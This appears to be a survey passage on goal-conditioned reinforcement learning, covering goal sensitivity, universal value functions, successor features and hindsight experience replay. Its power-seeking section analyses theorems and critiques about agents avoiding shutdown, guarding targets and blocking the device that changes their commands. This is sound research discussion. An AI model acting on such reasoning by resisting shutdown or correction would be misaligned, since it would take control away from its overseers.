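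A better measure is Modirshanechi and colleagues' *goal sensitivity*, the average improvement from giving the agent the right command instead of a random one. At the junction, if only the agent's final cell counts, a random command produces the right cell one time in ten, so goal sensitivity is the success rate minus 0.1. It is 0.9 for the competent agent, 0.4 for the weaker one, whichever door it falls back on, and 0 for the one that always walks to the same cell. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that for persistent goals and exact timing, average performance equals goal sensitivity plus 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states. Making such an agent better at reaching random targets is therefore the same as making its behaviour depend more on the command.

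### Power as average reachability

Turner and Tadepalli describe moves towards the larger set of outcomes as power-seeking. They take the idea from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a reward function R, let V*_R(s) be the value that an optimal policy obtains from s. Its average over a distribution of reward functions is the *average optimal value* of s. Turner and colleagues then make two corrections. They subtract the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

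POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The simplest reward function for a goal-conditioned agent is 1 at a single target state g and 0 everywhere else. With this reward, the bracket becomes the expected discounted number of future visits to g under the best policy:

γ P(S_1 = g) + γ² P(S_2 = g) + γ³ P(S_3 = g) + …

Multiplying this sum by (1 − γ)/γ gives the score for a persistent goal. If every state is equally likely to be the target, POWER(s) is therefore the best achievable persistent-goal score, averaged over all targets. Modirshanechi and colleagues write this quantity as J*(s). Power in this case is average discounted reachability, or how soon and how reliably an ideal agent could get from s to a random target and stay there.

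Suppose the agent at the junction can stay in any cell and can move between any two right-hand cells in one step. If all ten cells are equally likely targets, its power is 0.9 in every right-hand cell and 0.1 in the left cell. These figures assume an optimal agent. A trained agent in a right-hand cell may reach far fewer targets than the map allows.

The figures also depend on the distribution of goals. If each cell has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, power is 0.5 on the left and still 0.9 on the right, because these are the expected rewards of one cell and of the best of nine. If a user commands the left cell 80% of the time and divides the rest equally among the others, power is 0.8 in the left cell and 0.2 in a right-hand cell. Turner and colleagues point out this dependence. If only the state that represents shutdown is rewarded, that state has the most power.

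Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting permutations of the whole distribution. The cell that the user commands 80% of the time could be any of the ten, and in nine of those cases the right-hand side has more power. They compare this to a vote that the position with more options can't lose, as long as its options include a relabelled copy of the other position's.

### When the number of options settles nothing

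The result depends on what goals can refer to. Suppose the agent takes three actions after passing through a door, choosing from nine each time. Behind the right door, each action leads to a different cell, while behind the left door, all nine leave the agent where it is.

| What a goal can single out | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The final cell | 1 | 9 |
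| The sequence of cells | 1 | 729 |
| The sequence of cells and actions | 729 | 729 |

If goals can refer to actions as well as observations, both doors offer the same number of histories. Swapping the utilities of the left-hand and right-hand histories turns every utility function that favours the left door into one that favours the right, and vice versa. The tendency to favour one door therefore disappears. This is closely related to the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories.

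The middle row shows that dependence on the past doesn't by itself remove the tendency. A goal that specifies the sequence of cells also depends on the path, yet the right-hand door's advantage grows from 9 to 729. The prediction fails when the agent can value its actions directly, regardless of their effects. An ordinary goal-conditioned objective doesn't allow this because it rewards only states.

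Some options cannot be ranked even if goals concern only outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, with utility functions drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and something more. For example, if the right-hand side of the junction also led to the left cell, no cell would be reachable only through the left door.

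Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of control. With ten outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and then draws at random from the other nine. The second lets the agent pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome should choose the first, which raises its chance of success from 11/12 to 1.

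Goal-conditioned agents can have either kind of goal, because a target may cover one state or many. If a target covers m of the ten outcomes, ruling out a bad outcome succeeds with probability m/9, and boosting a good one succeeds with probability (m + 2)/12. The two are equal at m = 6, with boosting better below that and ruling out better above it. An agent with an exact target should therefore prefer to boost a single outcome, while one with the target "anywhere but the edge of the table" should prefer to rule one out. Any prediction about what kind of power the agent will prefer has to account for the range of targets that users can give it.

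This problem shrinks as an agent approaches what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power, whatever the agent's utility function, so the prediction doesn't depend on counting goals. Tarsney concludes that the theory is more informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents that many others keep in check.

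### A count of goals is not a forecast of commands

The count "nine of ten goals lead right" doesn't measure how often users issue each command. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their "most" weights every permutation equally, although people are more likely to specify some than others. AI designers, for example, usually try to specify good reward functions. Turner and colleagues reply that even a careful designer may find it hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The count doesn't establish this, though it may be true.

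The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* goes further, arguing that nobody can coherently assign equal probabilities to all the goals an unknown system might have. It compares the problem to drawing a random chord in a circle, where the odds of a long chord depend on how it is drawn. Without knowing the process that generates the goals, there are no correct probabilities to assign.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar point with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and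 value them similarly. If the latter, it's hard to see why the number of states should have mattered so much in the original argument.

The same method can reverse the count at the junction, where nine states lie to the right and one to the left. Painting a hundred numbered squares on the floor of the left cell, and counting each as a state, makes the count a hundred to nine in favour of the left. But for a goal-conditioned agent, the designer's set of goals determines whether the squares matter. If users can name only cells, all hundred squares satisfy a single command, whereas if they can name squares, a hundred different commands send the agent left.

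The process that generates the commands can also be inspected. Designers choose the distribution of targets in training, and an operator can record which targets users request afterwards. A measured frequency can then replace the count. This makes the prediction better founded but much less general, because it covers only these users and these commands.

Being switched off can be one of the targets. If the left cell contains the off switch, the competent agent switches itself off on command. This is only one of the ten goals, but it's the one a user would choose on noticing something wrong. Full retargetability therefore makes an agent easier to stop, even though its policies for the other nine targets avoid the off switch.

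This remedy works only if the user can enter a new command. In the formal model, g is not part of the state, so no action can affect it. But a physical agent's input device is part of the world, and the agent might reach its current target more often by blocking the device. Whether training encourages this depends on whether commands ever change during an episode and how a change affects the reward. In the standard set-up, one command lasts for the whole episode, so the agent never experiences a change.

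### How much power a target calls for

An agent may need very little power to achieve its target. If it can hold the target with certainty from the first step, it gets the maximum score for a persistent goal, and more resources can't improve that score. More resources can still benefit an agent that maximises an open-ended quantity such as money.

If the agent might lose its target, guarding it can be part of the optimal policy, even though the objective doesn't specify guarding. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each step carries a 1% risk that something removes the agent from its target permanently. Staying put then scores about 0.50. If the agent can safely spend ten steps bolting a door, return to the target and hold it for good, it scores 0.90. Even a detour of 69 steps would score higher than staying put. If the risk is only one in ten thousand per step, even a one-step detour slightly lowers the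 score. An objective that counts only the first arrival gives the agent no reason to guard its target.

### Trained agents and their goals

These calculations assume that the agent pursues the commanded goal, but training may have taught it something else. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so both "get the coin" and "reach the end" belong to this set. Distinguishing them requires a level with the coin elsewhere.

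Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down or carry on. The rewards of unseen states had no effect on training, so permuting them gives another reward function compatible with training. Shutdown yields its reward once, while a state that the agent can revisit yields its reward repeatedly. If γ is high enough, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that of every revisitable state. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them then makes carrying on optimal. With n revisitable states there are n such swaps, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that, among the compatible goals that favour either option, at least n in every n + 1 favour avoiding shutdown. With nine revisitable states, that is at least 90%.

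Suppose a goal-conditioned agent has learned to pursue exactly what the user commands, and the user commands a state from training. That state is unreachable from the new situation, so the agent has no reason to prefer either shutting down or avoiding shutdown. The theorem predicts shutdown avoidance only if the network has learned a goal that also assigns value to some of the unseen states.

The proof also requires the learned goal to be a random draw from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list this as a simplifying assumption, along with the agent learning a goal at all. The objection to counting is more serious here than it was for commands, because an operator can record commands but can't see a learned goal in the input. Nobody has shown that training picks evenly among the goals that fit the data.

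Thorstad's main objection is that an agent doesn't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because doing so would conflict with other values. To show that AI systems threaten humanity, one would have to show not only that power would be useful to them, but that they would pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers people.

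Thorstad also argues that permuting an agent's values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if we swapped the two values. But this doesn't mean the person was close to being a robber, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make that more likely.

The argument about permutations is much weaker against goal-conditioned agents, because their goals are routinely permuted: the next user may command a different cell. The bank robbery example is also less reassuring here, because the objective contains nothing comparable to Thorstad's scruples unless the designer adds other terms. The box-pushing arm should therefore prefer the route through the glass.

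However, what would help a trained network reach a target can still differ from what it pursues. For five targets, the weaker agent went left even though the right-hand door would have helped. The door is useful because of the map's layout, which doesn't guarantee that the network will use it.

None of these theorems shows that goal-conditioned agents will seek power over people. Going through the right-hand door keeps nine cells within reach and takes nothing from anyone. Tarsney notes that power in this sense needn't be competitive. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible outcomes and won't give way. Whether this happens depends on the targets and on who else is affected.

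## Simulation experiments: universal value functions

A goal-conditioned agent can't practise every pair of start and target. An empty 8-by-8 grid already has 4,032 pairs, and a robot arm has infinitely many. The agent therefore has to estimate values for pairs it has never tried. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed a single function V(s, g) that generalises over targets g as an ordinary value function generalises over states s. Horde had used a separate learner for each target, so training on one target didn't help with the target next to it.

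### Two ways to build the function

Each goal has its own reward and discount factor. In most of the experiments, the goal is a single state g. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering g and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor drops to 0 at g. V(s, g) is therefore the expected discounted reward for reaching g from s, with no time limit. In a deterministic grid, it effectively measures distance, since a goal five steps away has a value of γ⁴.

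The most direct design joins s and g end to end, feeds them to one neural network as a single input, and reads off the value. Schaul and colleagues call this the *concatenated* architecture. Their *two-stream* architecture has two networks. One turns the state into a list of n numbers, the *state embedding* φ(s), and the other turns the goal into a *goal embedding* ψ(g) of the same length. A simple function h combines the lists, usually the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

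V(s, g) = φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + … + φₙ(s)ψₙ(g)

Because the goals are also states, the two networks can share their first layers. Learning about a place as a starting point can then help the agent when that place is the target.

### Filling in a table

Either architecture can be trained directly by reducing the error between its output and known values. For the two-stream design, Schaul and colleagues also devised a two-stage method. They first write the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and look for embeddings whose dot products reproduce the entries. This stage ignores what the states and goals look like. They then train the state network to output each row's embedding and the goal network to output each column's embedding.

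Suppose a doorway joins two rooms. Cells A, B and C are in a line one, two and three steps to its left, and cells X, Y and Z are one, two and three steps to its right. The values of the left-hand cells for targets on the right, with γ = 0.5, are as follows, with one entry missing.

| Start | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.125 | ? |
| C | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 |

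Every route passes through the doorway, so the length of a route is the distance from the start to the doorway plus the distance from the doorway to the target. Adding distances means multiplying values, so one number per state and one per goal are enough. If φ(A) = 1, the top row gives ψ(X) = 0.5, ψ(Y) = 0.25 and ψ(Z) = 0.125, and the column for X gives φ(B) = 0.5 and φ(C) = 0.25. The missing entry is φ(B) × ψ(Z) = 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. This is correct because Z is five steps from B and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625.

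The *rank* of a table is the smallest n for which embeddings of n numbers reproduce it exactly. This table has rank 1. If we add a target W one step to the left of C, its values are 0.25 from A, 0.5 from B and 1 from C. These values rise from A to C, while those for the other targets fall. No single number ψ(W) can produce that column, so each embedding needs a second number. The method works well if embeddings with a small n closely approximate a large table.

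If the table has no known values for a goal Z, factorising it can't determine ψ(Z), because every choice fits equally well. The goal network can still produce an embedding from a description of Z, such as coordinates or an image, because it has learnt how such descriptions relate to embeddings. Predicting values for a missing goal therefore tests the network as well as the factorisation, whereas factorisation alone can estimate the value of a missing state-goal pair.

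On a pair of 7×7 rooms, the two-stage method learnt about ten times faster than direct training. In their slides on the work, Schaul and colleagues give a speedup of 10 to 100 times. The concatenated network can't use the method, because it has no separate embeddings to fit.

### Unseen targets when the correct values are known

In the first group of experiments, the researchers supplied the true values for the training pairs to separate generalisation from the difficulty of learning values by trial and error. Their main measure was *policy quality*, the discounted reward, averaged over starting states, of an agent that favours actions with high estimated values but sometimes picks others. They scaled it so that random behaviour scored 0% and optimal behaviour 100%.

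With tables instead of networks, policy quality reached the optimum at a low rank, while the estimated values kept improving as the rank rose. This makes sense because an agent that moves towards the best neighbouring cell only needs the order of its neighbours to be right. Policy quality declined gradually when the researchers removed up to 80% of the entries.

The researchers then tested goals that were entirely absent from training, using Lava World, a grid where touching lava is fatal. The networks received two images of a 7×7 room, one showing the current state and the other the desired state. They trained on a random half of the possible goals, and with embeddings of seven numbers, policy quality on those goals was about 90%. The researchers show the results for the other half as learning curves and describe the policy quality as useful.

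This test is fairly easy. With half of the cells used as training goals, a cell with four open neighbours has about a 1 in 16 chance of having no training goal next to it. The agent had also seen every held-out goal as a starting state. Generalizing to the held-out goals is still useful because it halves the number of goals that need training, but the test doesn't show how well the agent would do on goals further from the training goals.

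A harder test used a maze of four connected rooms, with the training goals in three rooms and the test goals in the fourth. The networks shared their first layers, and the training data included starting states in the fourth room, so the room was new only as a goal. Policy quality on the test goals was 24% ± 8 percentage points.

Schaul and colleagues describe the resulting policy as likely to reach those goals. That can be true despite the score of 24%, because policy quality falls when the agent arrives late. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always arrives 13 or 14 steps late earns about a quarter of the optimal reward, so the score can't be read as the share of targets reached. The agent was still much closer to random behaviour than to optimal behaviour, in a room whose layout its training data had covered.

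### Learning the values from reward

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no table of true values. Horde's demons can estimate them instead, with one demon for each goal, and the two-stage method then builds a universal function from their estimates. In a Lava World with three rooms, Schaul and colleagues trained 12 demons and tested the resulting function on 25 other goals. The mean squared error was 0.6 on the training goals and 0.4 on the unseen ones. If the values ran from 0 to 1, a constant guess of 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25, so these errors are either large or on another scale. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the unseen goals were harder.

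The researchers also tried the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze. Eating each pellet was a separate goal, described by the pellet's screen coordinates, and 150 demons learnt from the screen images. The universal function learnt from 29 of the demons and predicted values for five pellets outside that set. On coloured maps, its predictions look similar to those of the demons trained on the same five pellets. This is encouraging for a game with visual input, but the evidence is thin. The reference values were also estimates, and the researchers tested the agent's play only in preliminary experiments, reporting "decent" policy quality without measurements.

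The more direct solution is Q-learning with a goal input. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the update for any goal g is

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [r_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and r_g and γ_g are the reward and discount factor for g. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the bracket. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. As with Kaelbling's table, a single step of experience can update the estimates for every goal.

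The same features can make training unstable. Suppose one adjustable weight w, currently positive, sets the value estimates for two successive states, w for s and 2w for s′. If the reward is 0 and γ = 0.9, the update pulls the estimate for s up towards 1.8w. Raising w also raises the estimate for s′, so the next target is higher still. Updates at s′ could correct the error, but they may be rare if the agent seldom goes there. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes such runaway estimates to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective.

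*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examines the combination that makes divergence possible, which is estimates that share weights, bootstrapping, and *off-policy* learning, or learning from experience generated by a different policy than the one being improved. A universal value function is especially vulnerable because its weights serve all goals as well as all states, so an error for one goal can spread to others. Most of its updates are also off-policy, because the agent pursues one goal while learning about many. Training only on the goal being pursued would waste most of the experience, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), on-policy training can diverge too.

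Schaul and colleagues found that smaller learning rates sometimes helped but slowed training. They also replaced the dot product with γ raised to the power of the distance between the two embeddings, which is always between 0 and 1, so the estimates can't grow without limit. In a Lava World with two 10×10 rooms, they held out various fractions of the state–goal pairs. The function generalised well if training included at least about a quarter of the pairs, although policy quality stayed below 100%. As in the tests with tables, the agent could have met a held-out pair's state and goal separately, so this test is easier than the one with the fourth room.

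### How far the generalisation goes

Schaul and colleagues state in their abstract that a universal value function "can successfully generalise to previously unseen goals". Their experiments support this for goals scattered among the training goals. For goals in an untrained region, the 24% result shows some transfer but is hard to call a success. Users can expect an agent given a goal in such a region to do better than chance but much worse than it does elsewhere.

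Further training narrows the gap quickly. In a three-room Lava World, a function already trained on one set of goals performed well on another set after about 1,000 samples, while a function trained from scratch needed 100,000. The embeddings evidently contained much useful information for the new goals, even where they weren't accurate enough to act on immediately.

Learning from reward can also fail on the training goals. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained concatenated value networks with bootstrapping on an empty 8×8 grid. The targets came from the whole grid, so none were held out. Across 20 runs that differed only in random seed, the success rate averaged 44% and ranged from 26% to 67%. Training more often on targets at the edges, which are harder to reach, raised the average only to 46%. Agents succeeded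 in 36% of training episodes with bootstrapping and 19% without it, so removing bootstrapping, the source of instability, would not have helped here.

Dash's agents always took the action with the highest estimated value, so it was possible to trace where the agent ended up from every starting point. Some agents stopped at the wrong cell or went round in a loop. Others reached a cell beside the target but didn't step onto it. This last failure often signalled a low success rate, so Dash flagged any target that the agent stepped onto from no more than half of the neighbouring cells. About 92% of the flagged targets had low success rates, and the rule caught 93% of all targets with low success rates.

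A policy needs only the order of neighbouring cells to be right, but these failures show that errors in that order can trap an agent. If the estimates rank two adjacent cells as each other's best neighbour, an agent that always follows the estimates will move between those cells forever, however good they are elsewhere. The agents in Schaul and colleagues' tests sometimes took other actions, so they could escape such loops.

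### Successor features

A universal value function handles a new task well only if values change smoothly with the task description. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) combined universal value functions with a method that doesn't rely on this smoothness. They describe each task by the rewards it gives for certain events. In their main experiment, the events were picking up a television, a ball, a hat or a balloon in a simulated three-dimensional room. A policy's *successor features* are the expected discounted counts of each event when the agent follows that policy.

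Suppose one policy is expected to collect five televisions and two balls, and another one television and six balls. If a new task gives 1 point for each television and −1 for each ball, the first policy is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the second 1 − 6 = −5. The agent can calculate these values without training on the new task. At each step, it calculates the value of taking each available action and then following each known policy, and chooses the action with the highest value. If the successor features are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every known policy.

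The list of policies can still be too short. Borsa and colleagues give the example of a traveller with one policy for finding the best coffee and another for finding the best food. When the traveller wants both, a café that serves both may be the best choice, but neither policy leads there. Their network therefore takes a description of a policy as an extra input, so it can estimate successor features for policies the agent has never followed.

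The researchers trained agents on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and tested them on other combinations, including some with penalties. All the agents did quite well without further training, but those with successor features did considerably better than those with an ordinary universal value function. Using the policies for the four training tasks worked better than relying on the network's estimate for the new task's own policy. Adding that estimate to the four policies sometimes worsened performance, probably because it was inaccurate. When training covered a wider range of policies, the new task's own policy did almost as well as the four training policies.

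The score in these tasks depends on objects collected along the way, so the tasks aren't goals over states. But if the events are visits to particular states, the successor features give the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The number for g is, up to a constant factor, the score for a persistent goal. *Universal Successor Representations* (2018) takes this kind of approach, with predictions that generalise over goals as well as states.

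### Two streams in current methods

*Forward-backward* methods factorise another large table, the count of future visits. They approximate the visits to a future state by the dot product of two embeddings, one for the current state and action and one for the future state (*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a controller for humanoid robots in this way. Contrastive methods also use two such embeddings but train them by a different rule.

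Researchers disagree about how restrictive the dot product is. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear value networks*, argue that it can't represent values well in complex environments, because the goal embedding stays the same wherever the agent is. If a wall blocks the direct route, the right direction depends on the agent's position, and the state network alone has to account for that. Their version also gives the current state to the goal network. It learnt faster than a single network on four of eight simulated robot-arm tasks and six of eight tasks with a simulated hand, and matched it on the others.

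Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, point out that the dot product can approximate any continuous function of state and goal to any accuracy. The two positions are compatible, because this result puts no limit on the length of the embeddings. For a finite table, a state's embedding could list its value for every goal, and a goal's embedding could pick out one entry. That would reproduce the table perfectly but predict nothing about a missing entry. Short embeddings can't represent every possible table, and this restriction makes generalisation possible.

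Park and colleagues use the two-stream function to learn goal embeddings, which they pass to a separate agent. On 13 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average score of one standard method from 34 to 41 out of 100. Choosing actions directly from the two-stream function gave worse results on five of the six tasks they compared, but raised the score on the sixth, a large maze, from 28 to 58. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) ranks actions with the two-stream function. For a fixed goal, the goal embedding gives the direction in which the state embedding must move for the value to rise fastest, so the method favours actions that move the state embedding in that direction.

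Processing the goal separately failed completely on puzzles in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. An agent that received the current and desired camera images stacked together scored 22 on a 3×3 puzzle and 65 on a 4×4 one. The same method scored 0 on both when it processed the images separately, as did every method that learnt goal embeddings. Solving the puzzle requires comparing the two images button by button, which is presumably harder after a network has compressed one without access to the other.

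Park and colleagues suggested making the goal embedding depend on the current state, and *DAGR* (2026) does this while still building on the dot product. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the architecture by task. It uses separate state and goal encoders for mazes and for moving cubes, where progress resembles covering a distance. It uses a direct value function for button puzzles, because the number of presses still needed doesn't rise steadily with the distance between embeddings.

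## Simulation experiments: hindsight experience replay

Training a universal value function requires at least some episodes in which the agent reached a target. If the reward is 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else, an untrained agent may never produce one. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by treating the state that the agent did reach as if it had been the target. With this method, agents learned several tasks that they had failed to learn through ordinary goal-conditioned training. However, in environments where outcomes depend partly on chance, it makes agents overrate risky actions.

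### A reward that never changes

In the bit-flipping puzzle, the agent has n steps to turn one random string of n bits into another. With n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion strings, and the agent produces at most 40 new ones per episode. An agent that flips bits at random for a million episodes has at most about a 1 in 27,000 chance of ever matching a target.

Until the agent reaches the goal, every reward is −1. With γ = 0.98, a critic that outputs −50 for every state, action and goal fits this data exactly, because −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50. Such a critic values all actions equally, so it provides no signal for improving the policy.

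Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a DQN, a network that estimates Q for each action on a fixed list, to solve the puzzle. It solved the puzzle for strings of up to 50 bits with relabelling, but only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible strings, without it. The researchers argue that a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states wouldn't have helped, because the difficulty is the number of states, not a lack of variety in the states the agent visits. A reward based on the distance to the target would solve this puzzle, but such rewards are harder to design for more complicated tasks.

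### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm needs an off-policy learning method, a rule for picking extra goals, and a reward function that works for any goal. It starts with untrained networks and an empty *replay buffer*, which stores past transitions, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state.
2. At each step, choose an action from the current state and g, with some random variation for exploration, and note the next state.
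3. After the episode, compute each transition's reward for g, and store the transition with g and that reward.
4. Pick additional goals. The simplest rule picks only m(s_T), the goal that the final state achieves.
5. For each additional goal g′, compute the reward again as if g′ had been the command, and store another copy of the transition with g′ and the new reward.
6. Draw random batches from the buffer and use them to update the networks.

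For the robot arm, each round consisted of 16 episodes followed by 40 updates, each on 128 transitions from a buffer of a million. Steps 4 and 5 are the only additions to ordinary replay, and they change only the goal and the reward.

Suppose an agent in a three-bit environment starts at 000 with the goal of reaching 111. It flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again, and ends at 001.

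| Transition | Reward for the command 111 | Reward after relabelling with 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 → 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 → 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 → 001 | −1 | 0 |

The relabelled copies contain a success, so the critic can learn from the last row that flipping the first bit of 101 produces 001. Later updates can then raise the value of moving from 100 to 101 when the goal is 001. With enough such examples, the network can learn that flipping any bit that differs from the target helps. The agent can then reach 111 even if it never did so in training.

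The agent took three flips to get from 000 to 001, although one would have been enough. Q-learning can still learn the direct route because relabelling doesn't mark the first flip as correct. The critic still compares its value with those of the alternatives, and once the direct flip appears in another episode, it gets a higher value.

Methods that imitate relabelled episodes lack this comparison. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL) trains the policy to repeat the actions that came before an achieved goal, so it would copy the detour. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) shows that this kind of imitation does not, in general, maximise performance.

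### What relabelling requires

The agent chose its three flips while aiming for 111, and would probably have chosen others if it had been aiming for 001. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives this as the reason relabelled data is off-policy. Q-learning can still use the data, as Kaelbling's table did, because an action's effect doesn't depend on the goal and the update uses the estimated best next action, not the one the agent took. Methods that learn only from the current policy's choices can't use the relabelled copies without adjustment. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapts one family of these methods by *importance sampling*, which gives each record more or less weight to correct for the difference between the policy that produced it and the policy being evaluated.

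Relabelling also needs the mapping m from a state to the goal it achieves. This mapping is trivial for strings and box positions. The query method of Vélez García and colleagues in effect varies m and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

Finding the achieved goal is harder when commands are sentences. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions. It relabels failed attempts at a difficult task with tasks the robot did accomplish, and trains on those so that progress carries over to the difficult one. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabels language agents' failed runs and uses them to write advice for later runs. Relabelling raised the share of runs that count as passes from 50% to about 66%, and the remaining failures help prevent overconfidence.

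### Results on the simulated arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested three tasks with a simulated robot arm. In pushing, the arm moves a box to a target within its reach. In sliding, it hits a puck so that the puck stops within 20 cm of a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, the target is 10 to 45 cm above the table, so the arm has to grasp the box. They trained the arm with DDPG, an off-policy method that can handle continuous actions.

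Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited states produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five training runs. Pushing and pick-and-place each took about two and a half hours of training on eight processor cores. Half of the training episodes for pick-and-place began with the box already in the gripper, which made the task easier to learn. The researchers later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

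Andrychowicz and colleagues then repeated the training with the same target in every episode. Relabelling still made a large difference, but on these tasks the agents learnt faster when the targets varied. They therefore recommend training on many targets even if only one matters.

The researchers tried several distance-based rewards, and all of them failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. Some depended on the distance after each action and others on how much the action had reduced it. Rescaling the distances, capping them and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't work either. Other projects had succeeded with more complicated shaped rewards, so the researchers don't conclude that shaping rewards is useless. But designing a good shaped reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and may be little easier than programming the behaviour by hand.

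### Which achieved goals to use

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four sources of extra goals: the final state of the episode, later states of the same episode, any states of the same episode, and any states from the whole of training. For the last three, they drew k goals for each transition. Every source except states from the whole of training solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. Only later states of the same episode, with k = 4 or 8, came close to solving sliding. This makes sense because an action can help to bring about later states but not earlier ones.

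Performance fell when k rose above 8. The researchers attribute the decline to a shortage of records that keep their original goal, which make up only one in nine at k = 8. *SUN* (2026), which uses the same technique, explains that the balance matters because the critic needs examples of both reaching a goal and missing it. Early in training, nearly all the original records are misses, and relabelling supplies the successes.

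Relabelling, however, doesn't take the agent to new states. Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, point out that if the commanded targets are far from the start, exploration rarely gets near them, and the agent learns only about places near the start. In mazes where every move has an opposite, they also store each transition in reverse, with an earlier state as its goal. An agent that has walked from A to B then has a record of walking from B to A. This improved learning in several mazes, but it requires a formula for the reverse action, and some actions, such as breaking a glass, can't be reversed.

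### Trials on a physical robot

Andrychowicz and colleagues also transferred a pick-and-place policy to a physical arm without further training. A separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image at the start of each trial. The researchers entered this estimate into the simulator, ran the policy there, and sent the simulated joint angles to the physical arm after every step. The policy therefore received no information about the real box after the trial began, and couldn't have corrected a slip.

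The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The researchers blamed small errors in the estimated position, because the policy had trained on exact positions. After they retrained it with random errors (standard deviation 1 cm) added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. The explanation is plausible, but ten trials are limited evidence. If retraining had no effect and the three failures fell at random among the ten trials, all three would still come before retraining 1 time in 12.

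### How relabelling overrates luck

Suppose a risky action reaches state g 10% of the time and otherwise ends somewhere else, and the agent cannot try again in that episode. The agent takes this action in 1,000 episodes, and g is the goal in 100 of them. Relabelling then adds one copy of each episode, with the state the agent reached as the goal.

| Records with the goal g | Successes | Failures |
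|---|---|---|
| From the 100 episodes that commanded g | 10 | 90 |
| From the 100 episodes that ended in g | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 90 |

The original records give the correct estimate of 0.10. But every relabelled record with the goal g is a success, because a record is relabelled with g only if the agent reached g. The 900 episodes that ended elsewhere are relabelled with other goals, so their relabelled records add no failures for g. The combined estimate is 110/200, or 0.55. With four relabelled copies of each episode instead of one, it would be 410/500, or 0.82.

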